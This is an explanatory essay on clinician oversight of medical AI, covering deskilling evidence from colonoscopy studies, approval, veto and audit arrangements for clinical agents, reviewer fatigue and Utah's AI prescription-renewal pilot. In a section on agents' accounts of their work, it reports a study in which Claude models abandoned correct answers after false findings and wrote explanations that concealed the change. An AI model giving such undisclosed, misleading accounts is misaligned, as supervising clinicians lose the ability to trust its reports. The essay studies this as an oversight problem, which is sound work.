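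### The case for AI that needs little review

The law professor Nicholson Price argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that regulators and hospitals leave much of the work of making AI safe to "the individual provider in the room", and that research shows providers are poorly prepared for it. He told Michigan Law that double-checking takes time they don't have, and that they learn to defer to a machine that is usually right.

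His other objection is that there may be no clinician available to review the AI's answer. AI could bring specialist care to places without specialists, but it is of little use there if a specialist has to confirm every result. The FDA accepted this reasoning for one task in 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. Patients with a positive result then see a specialist. In a town with no ophthalmologist, the relevant comparison is between the AI alone and no eye examination, and few studies of clinicians and AI make that comparison.

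Price doesn't propose removing clinicians everywhere. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants hospitals to give reviewers a clear, limited job for now, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to have developers test AI with minimal clinician oversight, and he wants experts to audit random samples of its work once it is in use.

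The evidence supports Price's criticism of review better than it supports his alternative. Studies in which the AI outscored doctors mostly used prepared cases, and neither MASAI nor the Kenyan trial let the AI decide alone. Audits also need someone who can recognise a wrong answer, and Price himself writes in a later article, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026), that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. A clinic that can't afford a specialist will probably struggle to audit software that does a specialist's work, so a regulator or a larger hospital would have to do it.

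### What a reviewer can add

The best argument for having a clinician review the AI's answer is that she may know something the AI doesn't. If an AI recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, and the patient has just mentioned that she is pregnant, the doctor can correct the error with near certainty, even if she is generally less skilled than the AI. The radiologists in Agarwal's study also did better when they had the patient's history, which the AI lacked. This advantage shrinks if the AI gets the whole record and listens to the consultation, and doctors don't have this advantage when they sign off drafts for patients they have never met.

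A second argument concerns rare, catastrophic errors. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that AI fails on the kinds of patients that were scarce in its training data. They cite a test of five general-purpose models on a brain scan, in which one model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side. The two conditions need very different treatment. They also argue that population statistics can't give certainty about one patient. That is true, but it also applies to doctors' judgement, because doctors learn from other patients too.

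The joint-accuracy formula counts all errors equally, so it can undervalue a reviewer who catches the worst ones. Multiplying each side of the break-even condition by the average harm of its errors allows for this. Suppose an AI is 99% accurate and a clinician keeps 99% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases she corrects four errors and adds about ten. Her review still prevents more harm than it causes if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than two and a half times as harmful as those she adds. A reviewer who intervened only when an answer looked dangerous would meet that condition more easily than one who revised every answer she would have worded differently.

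However, reviewers are not especially likely to catch an error just because it is serious. The UCSF nurse, for example, gave a child 38½ tablets. Rare errors are also the hardest to keep watching for. A claim that clinicians protect patients from catastrophes needs evidence of how many they stop, and averages over ordinary cases don't provide it.

The third argument is accountability. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists the ability to bear responsibility among the things AI lacks, and 13 of the papers that Strong and colleagues reviewed hold that the clinician remains responsible. Patients have good reason to want a person who can explain a decision and answer for it. But making a clinician responsible doesn't make her better at finding errors, and the developer and the hospital may have influenced the decision more than she did.

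Some organisations therefore support review but don't want to depend on it. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) wants clinicians to stay involved wherever AI supports care, but calls relying solely on oversight by clinicians or industry "inadequate". A commentary described by Duke Health says a clinician's judgement can protect patients only if she knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it, and can intervene in practice. Even a skilled doctor doesn't have enough time if she gets only 20 seconds for each draft.

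## Do clinicians lose the skills that checking requires?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel lining through a camera while AI software draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. To find polyps the software missed, she has to search the picture as thoroughly as she did before the hospital installed it. But if the software is usually right, she can do most of her work by judging the boxes and gets little practice at searching, the same problem Bainbridge's control-room operators had.

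The loss of skill is hard to see while the AI works well. For example, an AI might be right in 95% of cases, and a clinician might accept 99% of its right answers. If the share of its wrong answers that she corrects falls from 40% to 20%, their joint accuracy drops by only one percentage point, from about 96% to 95%. If the AI's accuracy later falls to 70%, the same loss of skill lowers their joint accuracy by six points, from about 81% to 75%.

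### Losing a skill, never learning it, learning it wrongly

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the gradual loss of a skill that a person no longer practices because AI has taken it over. Medical educators distinguish it from "never-skilling", where a trainee relies on AI from the start and never acquires the skill, and "mis-skilling", where the trainee learns the AI's mistakes as correct.

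A deskilled doctor may recover with practice, but a never-skilled one needs teaching. A mis-skilled doctor has to unlearn something, and practice by itself could reinforce the mistake. For example, if polyp software often fails to mark flat, pale growths, a trainee who learns from the boxes it draws may come to see those growths as normal. Similarly, in a 2023 study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, volunteers who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the help stopped.

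*AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of these harms because a clinician's scores fall below her earlier ones, but the decline is visible only if someone still tests her without the AI.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known clinical evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres started using it. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

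The centres installed the AI in late 2021 for a trial in which it switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared about three months before installation with about three months after, and left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the AI in place. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

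Detection without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds ratio, adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. The later figures in the table come from subtracting each centre's earlier counts from its published totals.

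| Centre | Before AI | After AI, in colonoscopies without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues noted that the large falls at the two best centres could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell most at those centres, but it doesn't explain the fall across all four well, unless their rates happened to be unusually high when the study began. The fall was also concentrated among the five women on the staff, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance.

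### Other explanations for the fall

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland's suspension of its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than that count did.

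The same explanation strengthens another objection, that patients from the waiting list may have differed from earlier ones. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The researchers adjusted for sex and age but could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown in 37% of cases.

The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before the AI was introduced, although chance could explain the difference. In the randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. If only unaided skill had changed, the AI should have made up for some or all of the loss. A rate this low with AI suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or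 that something else affected every colonoscopy in those months.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics also object that two of the study's secondary results, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first result is weak support for this objection, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% was nearly the same proportion as the main result and narrowly missed statistical significance. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but they were so rare that the study could have missed a large change.

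Osmani also doubted that doctors with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to draw a box may search less without it, even though she could still search well if she tried. Joel Troya and colleagues reported in 2022 that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they used AI, which fits this account. The Polish researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were searching less.

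While it lasted, a change of habit would harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but it should be easier to reverse. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

If the effect is real, it also complicates the evidence that AI helps. In the Polish centres, detection was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it in the same months, but AI seemed to help only because detection without it had fallen. Budzyń and colleagues think a similar decline could have exaggerated the benefit in earlier randomised trials, if the doctors in those trials also alternated between working with and without AI.

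### Studies that found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct clinical evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A larger study with a different design, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no such evidence. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The 2026 study followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

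| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so the data are consistent with a fall of about five points.

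The AI also made no detectable difference to the experienced doctors while they had it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they had little reason to lose skill by using it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but the last phase came on average about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

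Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Both results could be true if the effect is a habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. The clinicians most at risk would then be those who use AI on most days and occasionally have to work without it, for example during a computer failure.

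A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unassisted detection over three years, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An editorial called this result *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may learn a lot in three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Trainees

Trainees are at greater risk because they may not yet have the skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to those who had trained conventionally, and concluded that training with AI improved their later independent work. This is the right kind of comparison, but the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

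Other colonoscopy studies have compared trainees' results with and without AI. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, five trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of 33 colonoscopies with AI and 27.2% of 81 without it. The difference shows how much AI might add to beginners' results, but it does not measure what they have learned. Studies also disagree on who benefits. *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes a Danish study in which experienced doctors improved with AI and inexperienced ones did not, the reverse of the Norwegian result.

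Experiments outside medicine give more reason for concern. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which people who had brief AI help with mathematics or reading did worse when they continued alone, and programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. It also cites an experiment that found no later loss, and says that none of these results establishes a lasting loss.

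*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) is closer to the clinician's task because it tested how well people check information. People judged news items better while an AI was helping them, but became worse at spotting fake items on their own. Their ability to recognise real items stayed the same. If that also happened to clinicians, they would still accept good output but become worse at catching bad output.

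How people use AI help may matter more than how often they ask for it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked an AI for help did worse once they no longer had it. But their later skill depended more closely on how much of the reasoning they had kept doing themselves. People who found the puzzles hard may have asked for more help, so the AI may not have caused all of the difference.

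### What happened to pilots

Aviation researchers have studied the question for longer. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann reported in 2016 that airline pilots with less recent practice flew a manual approach less precisely in a simulator, and that recent practice mattered more than total experience. They compared groups of pilots rather than following the same pilots over time, so some of the difference may have other causes.

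In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Clinicians need similar skills to check an AI. A hospital that tested only whether doctors could still carry out a procedure by hand might miss a decline in these more important skills.

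### Practising without the AI

Airline pilots have to pass simulator tests every six months, and Robert Wachter told AAMC that medicine could learn from this. He suggested AI tools that sometimes test or coach their users instead of just giving answers. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "AI-off practice", periods of routine work or simulation with the AI turned off. They also want hospitals to audit performance with AI separately from performance without it. Another letter in the same issue recommended AI-off sessions for trainees.

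The Polish study was an accidental test of this remedy, with discouraging results. After the AI arrived, doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the study (47%) without it, and few hospitals would schedule that much unassisted work. If the fall in detection was real deskilling, this regular practice did not prevent it. Otherwise, the study gives no evidence that a remedy is necessary. Practice might work better with feedback, since a doctor who misses a polyp when working without AI usually never finds out.

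Auditing individual doctors is also difficult, because each performs too few unassisted colonoscopies. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 825 in each period. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first period and 34 in the second. A hospital could monitor a large group this way, but it would learn more about one doctor by testing her on recorded examinations in which experts have already found the polyps.

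Using recordings also avoids harm to patients. If AI does raise detection by eight percentage points, then for every 100 colonoscopies done without it, about eight patients would have adenomas that the doctor missed but would have found with AI.

Medical schools have responded mostly by changing how they teach. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) describes a George Washington University professor who sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed, a University of Georgia professor who tells students to use their brain first and AI second, and University of Missouri assignments in which students might look for errors in an AI's output. An educator AAMC interviewed wants trainees to learn to write a note before they get an AI scribe. In the American Medical Association's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*, another educator says teachers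 should ask what each task teaches before AI removes it, and find another way to teach that if necessary.

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are also adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees get it. These precautions are sensible, but nobody seems to have published a trial showing that any of them preserves clinicians' unaided skill. Such a trial could randomly assign doctors who use AI to scheduled practice or none, then test both groups without AI a year later.

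### Which skills can go?

Wachter does not think every lost skill matters. He told AAMC that he can no longer read a map and "that's fine". In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, he says the stethoscope made older ways of examining the heart and lungs obsolete. Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that, 15 to 20 years later, newer techniques can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

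Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who puts less effort into looking for polyps might put more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or misleading. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad, who wrote a commentary on the Polish study, told Rosenbluth that AI, unlike earlier technologies, needs long-term human supervision because its performance changes as the world around it does.

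Ahmad's point suggests a way to choose which skills to keep. A skill is fairly safe to lose if people who lack it can still tell when the tool fails and have another way to do the job. Someone whose phone stops showing a map knows at once that she needs directions. But when polyp software misses an adenoma, the screen looks normal, and only someone who can find adenomas without the software will notice.

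By that standard, a nurse can stop calculating doses by hand, but she still needs to recognise that 38 tablets is too many. A doctor can let software write the note if she can still take a history and examine the patient, because these give her evidence that the software may not have. She also needs to be able to diagnose on her own and recognise the kinds of patients for whom the tool is unreliable. Clinicians need confidence in their own judgement as well. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that clinical staff described losing skill in manual planning and quality checks. A physicist interviewed for the paper said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree."

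## What changes when the AI acts instead of advising?

When a doctor ignores an AI adviser, nothing happens to the patient until the doctor makes a decision, but an AI agent can go ahead without one. Whether the agent acts or waits when the doctor doesn't respond depends on how the hospital has set it up.

### One agent, one patient

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman goes home after a hospital stay for heart failure. The hospital has replaced one of her tablets, ramipril, with a newer drug, sacubitril-valsartan. Patients must not take the two together, because the combination can make the face and throat swell dangerously. An AI agent at her local clinic must now update her treatment.

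The agent first reads the hospital's letter and the clinic's record. It then reconciles the patient's medicines, merging the two lists into one list of what she should take from now on. The letter lists the new drug at the top but mentions stopping ramipril only in a paragraph on the third page. The agent misses that paragraph and keeps both drugs. Next it drafts orders for a blood test and a renewal of everything on the merged list. Finally it messages the patient that her prescriptions are ready and that she should take them all.

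The clinic can put a clinician into this sequence at different points.

| Arrangement | When she sees the orders | If she does nothing | What she can do about the ramipril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the agent sends them | They never go out | Stop it before it leaves the clinic |
| Veto window of, say, two hours | While they wait | They go out when the window closes | Stop it if she looks in time |
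| Audit | Days or weeks later | They have already gone out | Stop further doses and look for similar errors |

Requiring a doctor's approval before the AI acts can delay treatment, even though it looks like the safest option. If the doctor is away for three days, the patient may wait that long for her new heart drug. With a veto window, the AI acts unless the doctor objects in time, which avoids that delay and suits actions that are easy to undo. Auditing actions afterward prevents little harm to the patients whose cases the auditor reads, but it can reveal a fault before it affects many more patients.

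Some of the agent's actions are also harder to reverse than others. Reading and merging lists changes nothing outside the clinic. The doctor can cancel an order until the pharmacy dispenses it, but a correction to the message may arrive after the patient has swallowed both tablets. The setting also matters. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build, study or use health care AI in the United States. One, a professor of medicine, thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where follow-up allows correction, but not in an emergency room.

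A clinic might therefore let the agent read and merge freely and require approval only for orders and messages. In this case, though, the agent made the mistake while merging. When the doctor reviews the orders, she sees a list of drugs at normal doses, and the only reason to doubt it is on page three of a letter she hasn't opened.

### Small errors over many steps

Each stage of the task consists of smaller steps, such as opening a letter, matching a drug name or looking up a dose. If there are 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The agent would make at least one mistake for nearly one patient in five.

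| Accuracy of each step | 5 steps all right | 20 steps all right | 50 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To complete 99% of 20-step tasks without a mistake, an agent could make only about one error in every 2,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing later corrects them. Agents sometimes correct themselves. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chose adenosine for a young woman's racing heart, then switched to verapamil after it took her poorly controlled asthma into account and found a guideline that advised against adenosine. But one error can also cause others. Aránguiz Dias and her colleagues cite research on multi-agent medical systems in which agents that rarely made up information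 when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% when linked together. Mistakes early in the chain had left the later agents without the information they needed.

A clinician could check the AI's work after every step or once at the end. If she caught and fixed half of the errors at each of the 20 steps, the share of faultless tasks would rise from 82% to 90%. A single check at the end that caught and fixed half of the faulty tasks would raise it to 91%, with one interruption instead of 20. The likelihood that a check finds the error matters most. A final check may be less likely to find an early mistake, because later steps build on it and make it look consistent. The final check also has to come before any irreversible action.

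### When approval becomes a habit

Suppose the agent asks for approval at every step, and a doctor oversees 15 tasks a day, each with 20 steps. She gets 300 requests, of which about three are wrong. Reviewing all 300 at 20 seconds each takes 100 minutes. She would be right 99% of the time if she approved everything, and rare errors are the hardest to keep looking for.

This resembles alert fatigue, except that a doctor who clicks past an alert is going ahead with her own order. If she clicks past an approval request, the AI's order goes ahead, and no person may have thought about it.

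Some programmers already approve an AI agent's commands without examining them, according to interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted mostly of answers like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Others left the agent running and watched videos.

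The researchers then gave 36 people with basic or better Python skills six short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those 65 the extra checks were only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five more, they tested for a plausible but unrelated problem, and in another five they produced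 evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. A reviewer could catch this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, but not by rerunning the example. In the heart patient's case, the doctor could take each drug the patient used before admission and check the letter for what the hospital did with it. This would be more useful than the generic check of asking the agent whether the list is safe. But the doctor has to think of it herself, because a box marked "approve" does not prompt her to do it.

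Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. After participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

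Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. This fits the pattern among radiologists, in which skill at the task protects against error more than familiarity with the AI does, although the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. None of the participants was a clinician, and some thought the tasks too unimportant to check closely. The agent's code was faulty in two-thirds of the tasks, which is a higher rate than a hospital would tolerate but should also have made participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

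### The agent's account of its own work

A doctor who can't retrace 20 steps will probably read the agent's summary instead. For the heart patient, the summary might be "Two medicine lists merged, all current drugs renewed". It contains the same mistake as the orders, so comparing the two won't reveal it. The robot and the barcode scanner at UCSF had the same weakness.

A summary can also leave out how the agent reached its answer. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model answered first from the image alone, then again after the researchers introduced a false finding. In one condition the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to use, and in the other it was a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

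The most advanced model, Claude Opus 5, initially answered 13 cases correctly. It abandoned its correct answer in one of them after the tool's false finding and in ten after the radiologist's false finding. The least advanced, Claude Haiku 4.5, abandoned 83% of its correct answers after the tool's finding and 89% after the radiologist's.

Changing the answer may have been reasonable. Opus 5 answered only 72% of the questions correctly from the image alone, so a sensible agent would often defer to a specialist. The comparison between the tool and the radiologist is also harder to interpret than it looks, because their findings differed in format as well as source, and the models received the tool's finding only if they used the tool.

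The explanations are more worrying for a supervisor. When the models switched to a wrong answer, they almost never noted that the new finding conflicted with their earlier reading. In one case, Opus 5 first described both halves of the diaphragm as normally domed. After the radiologist's false claim, it reported that the normal dome shape was lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A doctor who read only the second explanation would think that two readers had independently seen the same thing. If the radiologist had entered the false finding in the chart by mistake, the agent would have made it look like a confirmed finding.

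This was a small pilot with no clinicians. One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 5, classified all the explanations, including its own. No human checked its classifications, so the finding about undisclosed changes is tentative. Telling the models to verify automated findings against the image seemed to make them follow the false ones less often, but it did not make their explanations more candid.

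### Does it help to see the agent's steps?

If the summary can mislead, a clinic could show the doctor what the agent did, including the searches it ran and the guidelines it found. Yan and colleagues tested something close to this with three American physicians and 315 cases with images, mostly from medical examinations. In June 2025 they collected answers from OpenAI's o3 (since superseded), with its tools on and with them off, and from the older GPT-4o. The physicians compared o3's reasoning with and without tools, and ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them.

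The researchers counted a wrong answer in first place as over-reliance and a right answer in second or third place as aversion. The totals below are calculated from their percentages.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | About 110 of 315 | About 70 of 315 |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 49 (23.9%) | 67 (27.4%) |
| Right answers not ranked first | 5 (4.6%) | 37 (52.9%) |

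Nearly all of the improvement was in the last row. Physicians rejected far fewer right answers from the version with tools. They ranked its wrong answers first almost as often, and chance could easily explain the difference (23.9% versus 27.4%).

The ranking also makes both errors hard to interpret. Physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, so when all three were wrong, their choice counted as over-reliance even if they would not have acted on any of them. When both versions of o3 were right, at most one could come first, so at least one right answer counted as rejected. The 52.9% may largely be due to physicians preferring a better-supported version of the same answer.

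Physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 265 cases, though it was right in only about 110, so in at least 155 cases they preferred reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The alternative was usually wrong too, so this preference was not in itself a mistake. But their most common reason for it was that the reasoning cited literature or guidelines, and a wrong answer can include such citations too. In 15 of the 50 cases where physicians did not trust the agent's reasoning, it was because the agent had misapplied the evidence it found.

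Yan and her co-authors chose o3 partly because newer models hid these steps from the user. A hospital that wants its doctors to check an agent's work may therefore depend on the vendor to show them those steps.

### How many agents can one clinician supervise?

Hospitals would gain most from agents if one clinician could supervise several. Robotics researchers call the largest number of machines a person can keep running the fan-out. A simple estimate divides the time a machine works unattended by the time it then needs from its supervisor, and adds one for the machine she is dealing with now:

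fan-out = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, a clinician can supervise at most 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 agents. While the first agent works, she can spend four minutes on each of the other five, returning to the first as its 20 minutes end.

That schedule has no slack. If one case takes her ten minutes, the other agents must wait or, if they work with a veto window, go ahead without her. Requests also won't arrive in turn. If the working times and attention times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of nearly six minutes with six agents and about two and a half minutes with four.

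She also has to remember which patient each agent is handling and whether it waits for her approval or goes ahead unless she objects. Otherwise, mode confusion will follow. If she needs an extra minute to pick up each case again, the limit falls from six to five.

Supervising six agents may still be unsafe with a fan-out of six, because the formula ignores whether four minutes is long enough to find a mistake. A manager could raise the limit to 11 by cutting each check to two minutes, and the clinic would look more productive even if clinicians missed more mistakes. Adam Oskowitz, whose company Doctronic makes the agent in the Utah programme described below, told the AP that handing over routine tasks could let doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today. That would require agents to work unattended for much longer, clinicians to check their work much faster, or most patients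 to get no check at all.

### Who supervises clinical agents now?

None of these experiments studied a clinician supervising an agent that acted on a patient's care. Yan's physicians ranked answers to exam cases, Dissanayake's participants supervised a working agent, but on software tasks, and Roy's models had no human supervisor. Older research on automation gives good reason to expect trouble, but nobody has measured how much occurs when a doctor oversees an agent's orders and messages.

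One reason may be that few such agents have been in use. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues concluded from their interviews that clinical agents "operate under near-total human oversight", because safety, regulation and liability rarely allow less. One researcher they interviewed called current systems "0% autonomous". A professor of biomedical engineering said an assistant for programming brain stimulators had cut the clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. Start-ups were concentrating on billing and insurance approvals, where a mistake is less likely to injure anyone.

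The 20 participants were interviewed between August and December 2025. They included many researchers and few practising clinicians, and some were referred by other participants, so the study is better evidence of what people in the field believed than of what every hospital was doing. The claim that no fully autonomous AI existed in clinical care was too broad, because IDx-DR had been grading retinal photographs without a specialist since 2018. But IDx-DR does one narrow task and doesn't prescribe. The claim was reasonable for agents that prescribe until Utah began an experiment designed to remove oversight in stages.

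### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions under a programme that lets the state waive some of its laws for companies testing AI. A patient confirms her identity online and answers questions about her medicines and health. The AI checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and can then renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days and send it to a pharmacy. If the AI can't settle a case, it passes the case to a doctor. It isn't allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

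That letter sets out three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians check a random sample. The programme moves from approval to audit, with no phase in which a renewal goes ahead unless a clinician objects in time.

Accounts differ on when each phase ends and how many decisions are reviewed. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, says the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers the next 1,000, with every decision reviewed. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that only 10% of cases will be checked in the second phase. These accounts imply very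 different amounts of evidence. Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients in all would provide little more than one review per drug.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April, asking it to suspend the programme and saying that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told the AP that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer.

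The state refused, arguing that the programme was already safe because a physician was reviewing every decision. That answer is reasonable for the first phase if the reviews work, but it does not address the later phases, which were the point of the programme.

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a blood result, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the cases the AI passed on did not need a physician. At these rates, for every 1,000 requests, physicians would question about 65 of the 720 recommended renewals and would consider about 87 of the 280 referrals unnecessary.

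Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher agreement rate of 97%, counting recommended renewals in which either the first reviewer or a second one agreed with the AI. But the second reviewer saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed, so the second review could only raise the rate. A fair test would also send the second reviewer some renewals that the first had approved.

Agreement between the reviewers and the AI is also weaker evidence than accuracy. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about black stools, a common sign of a bleeding ulcer, a reviewer might approve the blood thinner too. The state has started an independent review.

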